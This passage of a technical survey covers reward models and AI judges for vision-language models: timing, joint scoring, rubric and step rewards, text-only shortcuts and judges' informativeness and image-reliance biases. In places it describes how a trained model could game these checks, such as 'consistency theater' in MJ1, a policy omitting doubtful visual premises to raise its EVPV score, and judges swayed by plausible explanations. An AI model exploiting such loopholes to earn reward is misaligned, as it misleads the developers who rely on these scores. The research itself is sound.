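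The scalar model is faster because it only reads the image, question and answer, while a judge must also write its verdict one token at a time. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed 7-billion-parameter models of both kinds on a benchmark of 1,250 answer pairs. The scalar models took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds of processor time per pair, and the judges took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds. The slowest judge, which reasons before its verdict, was right on 71.8 percent of pairs (averaged over categories), compared with 68.8 percent for the best existing scalar model. Many developers can accept a twofold slowdown, but the slowdown grows with the length of the reasoning.

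If a scalar model gives a low score to the bookshop answer with the misread bar, the developer can't tell whether the misreading or the wording lowered the score. A judge can give reasons that the developer can compare with the chart, although the stated reasons are not always what produced the verdict.

Chen and colleagues tried to get some of this transparency at the speed of a scalar model. Their VL-MDR can score an answer on 21 qualities, such as object counting, diagram reasoning and harmful content. It uses the image and question to select the three most relevant qualities and give each a weight α_k, then computes

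$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

where s_k is the answer's score on quality k. A developer can see that the bookshop answer lost points on diagram reasoning, though not which bar was the problem. VL-MDR was as fast as the scalar models and matched the slowest judge's 71.8 percent. When they trained versions on the same 200,000 pairs, one with a single score reached 60.9 percent and VL-MDR 70.0.

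The training data may have inherited some errors from AI judges. Chen and colleagues started with 414,000 existing preference pairs and kept the 321,000 for which the judgments of three large VLMs all matched the original label. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes pairs that people had labelled correctly and the VLMs misjudged. Those pairs could have helped the new model avoid its judges' errors.

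### One answer at a time or several together

Scalar models usually score each answer alone, while judges often compare two. For a GRPO group of eight answers, individual scoring takes 8 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Developers often use both orders because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, found a cheaper way to compare. They put all N answers into one input, separated by markers, and had a scalar model produce a score for each. Training minimises

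$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss when N is 2. The model processes the image once for the whole group. Scoring four answers together took about half as long as scoring them separately when the input was an image, and as little as a quarter as long when it was a video.

The effect on accuracy depended on the base model. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8 percent over six benchmarks and separate scoring averaged 54.0. With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring averaged 65.1 percent and separate scoring 63.0, though separate scoring did better on three of the four image benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of reward model. Joint scoring raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, which tests conversation about images, from 54.6 to 60.2 percent, while separate scoring raised it to 55.8. A joint score is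 meaningful only within its group because it depends on the other answers present. This does not hurt GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score anyway.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, found that training a 7-billion-parameter VLM to judge answers raised its accuracy by 14.7 points. They also found that, after this training, scoring answers one at a time worked better on average than comparing them in pairs.

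A judge trained on one format may fail on another. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges to give yes/no verdicts on single images, many of them AI-generated, and then asked them to choose between two images. On safety, a judge trained by imitation had an F1 score of 49.4 out of 100, while the same model without this training scored 73.1. A judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict scored 82.2. On single images, the imitation-trained judge had scored higher than the reinforcement-trained one, at 89.5 against 85.2, so a test in the training format would have favored the judge that did worse at choosing between images.

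### How good are the judges?

Three benchmarks test reward models and judges by giving them two answers to the same prompt and counting how often they pick the one labelled as better, so random guessing scores about 50 percent.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the labels | Best score at launch | Best score in the 2026 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Existing preference data and drafts by GPT-4o, with human checks | 62.5% | 82.2% |
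| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Experts for most long answers, known answers for the rest | 72% | 82.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | Preference labels | about 76% | 77.0% |

VL-RewardBench consists mostly of answer pairs that small VLMs misjudge. Li and colleagues took existing pairs, including some from VLFeedback, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, had four small VLMs judge each one three times, and kept the 3,785 that all four misjudged. Human checks reduced these to 932. Another 318 pairs cover reasoning and did not go through this filter.

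Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28 percent, far worse than guessing, because it was one of the four small models used in the filter. The filter also complicates one of Li and colleagues' main findings, that judges fail mostly at perception. They based this on error rates above 67 percent on whether objects are present and what they are, compared with 41.8 percent on reasoning, but they had selected only the perception pairs for being hard to judge.

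Yang and colleagues' joint scorer, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 82.2 percent on VL-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-5's 75.0. Most of its lead comes from more training data, since the same design scored 62.1 percent when trained on about a sixth of the samples. Training data can also make this benchmark easier if it comes from the same sources as the test pairs. VL-MDR, for example, trained on data from four of the five preference collections that supplied the benchmark's 932 filtered pairs.

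Multimodal RewardBench covers general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model write ten answers and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that style would reveal little about which was correct. Experts then read the reasoning in the correct answers, and the team discarded 40 percent of the pairs because that reasoning was flawed, though an answer checker would have given those answers full reward.

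In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads this benchmark with 82.4 percent. VL-MDR and the MM-RLHF reward model have similar overall scores, at 69.0 and 67.1 percent, but differ widely on safety, where VL-MDR scores 51.2 percent, barely above guessing, and the MM-RLHF model scores 92.9 percent.

Only part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 concerns models that write about images. Its four subtasks, with 1,000 pairs each, cover image generation, image editing, conversations that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. A judge called MJ1 has the highest average score, 77.0 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 76.3. That 0.7-point gap on 4,000 pairs could be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on the reasoning subtask, 79.5 percent to 76.4. These comparisons stop at GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't show how well newer models judge.

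### MJ1: looking before judging

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, designed their judge around a weakness of long written verdicts. As a VLM writes more text, it pays less attention to the image, so by the time it gives a score it may be relying mostly on its own words. MJ1 therefore writes down what it sees at the start. Given the bookshop chart and two answers, it works in five stages:

1. It describes the images. Here it should note bars at 40,000 and 55,000.
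2. It lists the checkable claims in each answer, such as "the 2024 bar shows 60,000".
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description.
4. It compares the answers on a set of criteria. For reasoning about images there are seven, including accuracy, completeness and clarity.
5. It gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

RLAIF-V also split answers into claims, but its labeller answered a separate question about the image for each claim. MJ1 checks the claims against its own description, so if it misreads the 2024 bar as 60,000 in the first stage, it will approve the wrong answer in the third.

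Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They first trained it to imitate example judgments in this format and then used GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{consistent}}$$

The format term is worth up to 0.2 for producing all the required sections. The whole reward is zero if there are no readable scores. The correctness term is 1 if the judge picks the answer labeled as better.

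The consistency term is meant to reduce the model's bias towards one answer position. Without it, the model chose answer A about twice as often as answer B, although the labels were balanced. To compute the term, the researchers take a finished judgment and swap the two answers, along with every reference to A and B in the description, claims and checks. They then delete the last two stages and have the model write them again. The term is 1 if the preference reverses, as it should, and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the term largely removed the imbalance.

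A judge can reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped and still be wrong. A judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders earns 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2, the same as a judge that picks the better answer in the original order but not after the swap. Kumar and colleagues limit this problem by skipping any pair on which every sampled verdict was wrong. The swap also reuses the original description of the image, so it can't expose errors in that description, such as a misread bar. It tests whether the judge's conclusion follows from the description, whichever answer comes first.

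Prompting the base model to use the five-stage format, without any training, helped a little. On 500 pairs from each of two subtasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on image editing and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on reasoning. The reasoning gain is about nine verdicts in 500, which could be chance. Training helped far more, with MJ1 averaging 77.0 percent on the full benchmark, compared with 58.5 percent for the base model. Kumar and colleagues did not report a version trained without the consistency term, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the term.

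They tested whether consistency depends on the image, again with the untrained base model. Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with a blank grey square, and lowest with images shuffled between examples. Accuracy was close to chance with both the blank and the shuffled images. Their explanation is that with a blank image the model invents a description, which may agree with the answers by chance, while with a shuffled image it accurately describes the wrong scene, which the claims don't match.

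This shows that the description affects the verdict, and that an invented description can produce more consistent verdicts than an accurate description of the wrong picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the consistency reward with consistent verdicts that have nothing to do with the image, which they call "consistency theater". They think this is hard to do because the model must commit to its observations before giving a verdict. They add that the training data must include pairs that the text alone cannot settle, or the reward will not encourage the model to look at the image. The next section covers the wider problem of judges that decide from the text anyway.

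### Rubrics: criteria for each question

MJ1 uses the same criteria for every question of a given type. A rubric can instead list what a good answer to one specific question should contain, so the judge only has to check whether each item is there. For the bookshop chart, the items might be "reads 2023 as 40,000", "reads 2024 as 55,000" and "subtracts the first from the second".

Training requires these criteria for tens of thousands of questions. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived them from the model's own correct solutions. They sampled eight solutions to each problem, and when more than three reached the correct final answer, a text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compared those and listed the steps they had in common. The idea is that a step found in most correct solutions is probably needed, while a mistake that happened to lead to the right answer is unlikely to recur.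 This produced rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 problems, with three or four criteria each.

During training, a smaller text-only model checks which criteria a response meets. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the usual answer check:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

The bookshop response that misreads the bars as 65,000 and 50,000 but still arrives at 15,000 meets one of the three criteria. If λ is 0.5, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67, while a response that read the chart correctly gets 1. The judge detects the misreading without access to the chart because the criteria contain the correct values.

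Rubric scoring is only as good as its criteria. If most of the correct solutions share the same shortcut, the shortcut becomes a criterion, and a valid solution that uses an unusual method loses points. Problems that the model rarely solves have no rubric.

Jia and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if the written reasoning leads to it.

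| Training reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Answer check only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer check and a judge without rubrics | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Answer check and a judge with rubrics | 55.3% | 53.2% |

Answer checking alone raised accuracy by almost five points but strict accuracy by only two, so more than half of the accuracy gain came from correct answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. Compared with answer checking, rubrics raised accuracy by another 1.5 points and strict accuracy by another 6.2, but made each training step about 40 percent slower. Strict accuracy compares the reasoning with the answer and not with the image, so reasoning that misreads bars can still pass.

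In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write about seven criteria for each of 50,248 examples, using the image, the question and a reference answer. Some criteria concern what is visible in the image, some whether the conclusions follow, and some whether the response does what the user asked. Each is weighted by importance. Additional "pitfalls" describe likely hallucinations or reasoning errors, and a response that makes one of these errors loses its credit for both the answer and the other criteria.

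The judge that applies the criteria, Qwen3-VL-235B, can process images but receives only the response and the criterion. Any mistake Gemini made when it turned the picture into text therefore carries over into the reward.

Tian and colleagues also changed where the credit goes, which ordinary GRPO spreads evenly over the response. In V-Rubrics the judge quotes the sentence on which it based each decision, and the credit for that criterion stops at the end of the sentence. The advantage of token t is

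$$A_t = \alpha\, z(R_{\text{answer}}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j\, z(s_j)\, M_{j,t}$$

where s_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, ρ_j is the criterion's share of the total weight, and z compares a value with the rest of the group, as in GRPO. M is 1 up to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 after it.

Suppose that two of eight responses read the bars correctly and two reach the right answer, but one of the correct readers makes a mistake in the subtraction and gets the answer wrong. With α at 0.5 and half of the rubric weight on the reading, the wrong answer gives every token in that response −0.5 × 0.58 = −0.29. The correct reading adds 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.43 to the tokens up to and including the sentence that states it. Leaving the other criteria aside, training makes the reading more likely (+0.14) and the text after it less likely (−0.29), whereas an answer check alone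 would make both less likely.

On four tests of general ability and academic knowledge, the model averaged 66.3 percent after GRPO with answer checking and 68.0 percent with rubrics. Applying the same rubric score to the whole response gave 67.7 percent, so the rubrics account for most of the gain. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, where reading the image should matter most, the average was 61.9 percent with answer checking and 62.5 percent with rubrics, and rubrics slightly lowered the score on chart reasoning. A much stronger model wrote the rubrics, so the trained model may have learned knowledge from them as well as attention to the image.

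Before reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 874,000 examples, which lowered its average score on the first four tests from 67.6 to 64.9. Most of the later improvement on those tests made up for this loss.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. Step scores should help when one early mistake spoils an otherwise sound solution. In *ViLBench* (2025), however, neither approach was consistently better across vision-language tasks, and stronger VLMs were not always better scorers.

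A low score for a reasoning step about an image may mean that the reasoning is wrong or that the scorer has misread the image. The scorer may also give a high score to a fluent step that describes something not in the image. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a process reward model that approved a step about a "cylindrical hole" in a solid that had none.

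Their method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), checks what a solution assumes about the image separately from its logic. The policy states, for each step, which visual fact the step relies on, or that it relies on none. Another model reads the image once and lists the facts it finds, such as lengths, table entries and which lines are parallel. The method then gives each of the policy's M claims a support value p_j between 0 and 1 and combines them into a reliability score r, which scales the reward of every step that depends on the image:

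$$r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon+p_j)\Big), \qquad R_t = \sigma\big(\beta(r-\tau)\big)\,R_t^{\text{base}}$$

ε is a tiny constant, τ is a threshold, and β sets how sharp the threshold is. Steps that don't depend on the image keep their base reward, which lies between −1 and 1.

In the bookshop example, suppose the correct reading of the 2023 bar has support of 0.95 and the misreading of the 2024 bar has 0.05. Because one bad premise can ruin the whole solution, r is the geometric mean of the two, 0.22, rather than the ordinary average, 0.5. With τ at 0.5 and β at 10, the scaling factor is about 0.06. If the step scorer missed the error and gave every step 0.8, the rewards for both readings fall to about 0.05, while the subtraction keeps its 0.8. The correct reading loses most of its reward too because the whole solution has a single reliability score. Penalties shrink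 in the same way, so a visual step that deserved −0.8 would get about −0.05.

Wang and colleagues tested step scoring on VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for individual steps. Their own scorer reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model. Adding EVPV to existing judges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5. These gains must come from the extracted facts, which the judges also received as text. The scaling can't explain them, because a step counts as correct if its reward is positive, and multiplying by a positive factor never changes the sign.

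Scaling the rewards can change which solution is chosen in Best-of-N, because the choice depends on their size. With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-38B, choosing by EVPV's scores raised average accuracy from 45.4 to 55.2 percent, while choosing by VisualPRM's raised it to 50.7 percent. With the 8-billion-parameter version, EVPV and VisualPRM were almost equal, at 41.7 and 41.4 percent, and VisualPRM was clearly better on two of the six benchmarks.

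The scorer's performance depends on the quality of the extracted facts. Removing them lowered its F1 on VisualProcessBench by 5.4 points, and scrambling them lowered it by 7.6, so wrong facts were worse than none. Removing the image but keeping the facts lowered F1 by 12.5 points, so the facts evidently omit much of what the scorer needs to see. Rubric judges that work from text alone may have the same problem.

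Wang and colleagues used EVPV only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. The policy writes its own list of visual premises, and EVPV does not discount a step marked as needing no visual fact. A policy trained with this reward could therefore raise its score by leaving doubtful readings off the list.

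## Reward models and judges that decide from the text alone

MJ1's consistency reward can't teach a judge to use the image unless some training pairs are impossible to decide from the text alone. Three existing preference datasets contain few such pairs. A reward model that never receives the images can learn to pick the preferred answer in at least 85 percent of held-out pairs in each dataset, and 99.5 percent in one.

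### Labels that a model can learn without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, each on one of three datasets. VLFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4V, RLHF-V contains human corrections, and POVID pairs standard answers with versions that have hallucinations deliberately inserted. The researchers then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

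| Trained on | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent on pairs from the dataset used in training and 68.1 percent on pairs from other datasets. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID pairs but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data made little difference. A model trained on 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 instructions scored 78.8 percent on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 scored 79.3. Some of the drop on other datasets may reflect real differences in what counts as a better answer, since GPT-4V rated helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy, while RLHF-V's annotators corrected errors.

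Li and colleagues removed the images to test how much the models relied on the text. Removing them from both training and testing lowered average accuracy on familiar data by only 1.2 points. Removing them only from testing lowered it by 2.8 points. So even models trained with images had learned to predict most of the labels from the text.

POVID is an example of a dataset with such a text-only shortcut. The hallucinations inserted into its rejected answers often describe things the question did not ask about. If the question is what colour a bus is, for instance, an extra clause about a man with an umbrella marks the rejected answer whether or not there is a man in the picture. The reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they are true. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, the ordinary reward model and the text-only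 one both failed to score the correct answer higher.

Length is a more familiar shortcut. The preferred answer is longer in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's pairs, 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's and 31.5 percent of POVID's, so a model that learns from RLHF-V to favour long answers will do badly on POVID. But when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost little accuracy. They were also using other cues, which remain after a developer corrects for length.

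Some of what a reward model learns from text is legitimate, because people can often recognise a clear and relevant answer without the picture. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of how to train multimodal reward models, four of the seven preference datasets that brought significant gains contain only text. A text cue becomes a problem when it comes from how one dataset was built and predicts nothing in other datasets.

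### Measuring and repairing the shortcut

Li and colleagues use a text-only reward model as a stand-in for the shortcut. They train it on the same pairs as the ordinary reward model M, but without images, and call it M_t. On an unfamiliar dataset, they compare M's accuracy on the pairs that M_t gets right with its accuracy on the pairs that M_t gets wrong:

$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ right}) - \text{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ wrong})$$

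This difference, the shortcut-failure degradation, averaged 39.5 points over the six combinations of training and test data and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. A model that used images well would probably show some gap too, because ambiguous or mislabelled pairs are hard for any model. The average therefore somewhat overstates the reliance on shortcuts, but hard pairs alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

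Their repair uses the text-only model during training. For each pair, with L as the ordinary model's Bradley–Terry loss and L_t as the text-only model's, they compute a weight and multiply the ordinary loss by it:

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = w \cdot L$$

Suppose two answers about the bookshop chart differ only in one bar reading. The text-only model can't tell them apart, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the ordinary model's loss is 0.37, the pair's weight is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.37), or 0.65. In another pair, an irrelevant sentence identifies the rejected answer, and the text-only model's loss is only 0.05. If the ordinary model's loss is again 0.37, this pair's weight is 0.12. The pair that requires the chart therefore counts more than five times as much. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

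Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4 to 90.2. It also improved smaller versions of the model, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. A larger model alone was not enough, since all three sizes did poorly without reweighting when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

A Best-of-64 test, in which each reward model picked one of 64 answers by InternVL2-8B, shows the effect on answers more clearly. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. Selection by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted model raised it to 44.5. On LLaVA-Bench, the score was 73.3 without selection, 69.6 with the ordinary POVID model and 73.8 with the reweighted one. Both reweighted models therefore improved only slightly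 on no selection.

The choice of dataset mattered more than reweighting. A reward model trained on VLFeedback without reweighting reached 49.0 on MM-Vet, well above the reweighted RLHF-V model, and reweighting added 1.2 points. Reweighting can only raise the weight of pairs already in the data, and a dataset like POVID has very few pairs that a text-only model gets wrong.

### Judges that favour the fuller answer

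GPT-4o graded the answers in that Best-of-64 test, and as a judge it has a similar weakness. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked VLMs to choose between two answers to a question about an image, and then repeated the test with the image removed. They define image reliance as the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

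On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4o scored 66.45 percent with the image and 65.46 percent without it, an image reliance of 0.99 points. None of the six judges tested gained more than 3 points from the image, and two did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points. A small gain means that the image added almost nothing to a judge's agreement with people, but it does not prove that the judge ignored the image. If the image corrected a tenth of the verdicts and made another tenth wrong, the reliance would also be zero.

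Zou and colleagues found that the judges were following informativeness, which they define as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, such as explanations, facts or examples. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and its choices matched human choices in more than 90 percent of a sample. They then measured each judge's accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they preferred the less informative one. The difference is the informativeness bias:

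$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer more informative}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer less informative}}$$

For GPT-4o, these accuracies were 85.3 and 26.3 percent, a bias of 59.0 points. It chose the wrong answer almost three times out of four when the less informative answer was better.

This was hard to see on the benchmark because people preferred the more informative answer in about 68 percent of its pairs. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would match people's preferences in that share of pairs, which is higher than GPT-4o's score with the image. When Zou and colleagues balanced these pairs with ones where people preferred the less informative answer, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55 percent.

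In one example from Zou and colleagues, a photograph of a park bench is paired with the question of what the park is called. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible. The other gives an invented name and says it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when they asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image did not show the park's name.

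More informative answers are usually longer, so the bias might actually be a preference for longer answers. To check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, but no new information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed by at most five words in length. The bias shrank but remained large.

| Judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Informativeness bias (points) | Bias at equal length (points) |
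|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Padding may also make an answer worse to read, so some of the remaining bias could be a penalty for repetition. In the direct comparison, which does not have this problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy differed by 9.9 points between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. That difference is about a quarter of its informativeness bias.

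### Seeing the error and approving it anyway

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge approves an error it can see. They took correct answers and changed one visual detail in each, such as a colour, count or position, while leaving the reasoning intact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rank the correct version higher in 30.5 percent of pairs. In 14.0 percent of all pairs, it also gave a wrong answer when asked about the image directly, so it probably couldn't make out the detail. In the other 16.4 percent, it answered the direct question correctly but still misjudged the pair.

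Better visual perception would therefore fix only about half of these errors. Judges did much better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone. A benchmark whose wrong answers are badly argued can therefore overstate how well a judge perceives images.

Park and colleagues used about 3,000 sets of answers to train Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge. Each set has a correct answer, a version with a false visual detail, and a version with both a false detail and faulty reasoning. The judge receives a reward of 1 for ranking them in that order, 2/3 for swapping two neighbours, and 0 for reversing the order. Training lowered its error rate on answers with a changed visual detail from 23.5 to 14.3 percent.

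The test answers were made in the same way as the training answers, by editing correct ones, so the judge may have learned to spot signs of editing, as the POVID reward model did. On ordinary human-labelled pairs with ties left out, the judge's accuracy rose only from 62.3 to 64.5 percent.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without training. One obvious approach is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 26.3 to 31.8 percent on pairs where the less informative answer was better, but lowered it from 85.3 to 80.7 percent on the other pairs. Overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge had become too strict. In one case, it rejected an answer that correctly described where a sign stood, because that detail was missing from its reference.

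Their method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. For example, if an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 and the image doesn't show enough to tell, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

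The anchor covers every detail in both answers, so the judge has no reason to penalise a true detail as unsupported. The judge also has to check each claim against the image before it compares the answers.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5 to 75.8 percent. Accuracy rose to 45.3 percent on pairs where the less informative answer was better and to 90.1 percent on pairs where the more informative one was. Gains across eight judges and two benchmarks ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points, and models with weak vision gained least. Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors in both benchmarks by hand before testing, so their scores are not comparable with published results on the original labels.

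Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more often than right when the less informative answer was the better one, and its bias was still 44.8 points. Some errors in the answers carry over into the anchor. In one example, the correct figure was 5,200 million, one answer gave 5.2 million, and the judge copied the mistake. In another, the anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the more informative answer. The extra step also roughly doubled the time per judgment, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model, a considerable slowdown for a reward that must score every sampled answer.

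### When an irrelevant image changes the verdict

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and let an irrelevant image affect its decision. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen VLMs on 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be literal or figurative. The models had to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, using the sentence alone. Each model labelled every sentence without an image, with an image of the correct reading, and with an image of the opposite reading. In the main comparison, the prompt told the models to ignore the image.

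Adding an image of the correct reading changed 20.5 percent of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4 percent. Because prompt wording alone can change a model's answers, Omar and colleagues also kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6 percent of labels. The effect of adding an image is about 8 or 9 points above that baseline on average. GPT-5.2 changed 10.0 and 9.1 percent of its labels with an image and 7.7 percent with the edited prompt, a difference of about 2 points.

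The changes did not follow what the images showed. When a model gave different labels with the two images, only 37 percent of the differences were in the direction of the image, less than the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement with human annotators was 54.4 percent without an image, 53.7 percent with a correct one and 54.7 percent with a misleading one. Adding an image changed which items the models got right while barely changing the total, so accuracy alone would not reveal the effect.

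This experiment concerned labels for idioms, and its result may not apply to judges that compare answers. Both images also depicted a reading of the phrase, so it is unclear whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, combine the two requirements into the principle that a verdict should change when the facts change but not when only the presentation changes. They asked judges whether an agent had completed its task in a simple grid world, and showed the same run either as one composite image or as separate frames. GPT-5.4 always gave both layouts the same verdict, but it accepted only 6 percent of the successful runs, so its consistency came from answering "failed" to nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent but far more useful, accepting about 70 percent of the successful runs and usually rejecting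 the matching failures.

### Do newer judges look at the image?

The judges in Zou and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including newer ones, by having them score an answer from 1 to 10 and then score it again with the image replaced. If the original score is y and the new one is ŷ, the sensitivity is the share of the possible drop that occurred:

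$$\text{BD} = \text{average of } \frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

A score that falls from 9 to 3 when the picture is blacked out gives 6/8, or 0.75. For changes that should not affect the score, such as adding an irrelevant picture to a text-only task, they measured stability instead, where 1 means the score never changed.

| Judge | Sensitivity to a black image | Sensitivity to an unrelated image | Stability when an irrelevant image joins a text-only task |
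|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Average of all results | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro came close to what a judge should do. Its scores fell sharply when the visual evidence was removed and barely changed when the picture was irrelevant. GPT-5.1's scores were just as stable when the picture was irrelevant, but it also gave high scores to answers about a picture it could not see, so a strong model is evidently not always a good judge. Training a model to judge does not guarantee a good one either, since LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was fine-tuned as a judge, was among the least sensitive to missing evidence.

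Overall results changed little when Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could decline to score, though having to give a number even when the image was black could still be part of the problem. Prompting a judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately helped somewhat. The best prompt raised overall reliability from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini.

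A judge that looks at the image can still give too much weight to the text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models by adding a plausible explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7 percent when there was a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, down from 23.3 to 12.6 percent, so they were more willing to accept any answer. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points because the two effects nearly cancelled out.

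Explanations with no content did not have this effect, and explanations borrowed from other questions made judges reject answers more often, so the judges were responding to specific support for the answer. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than ordinary justifications. This is a problem for training because a policy routinely produces ordinary justifications.

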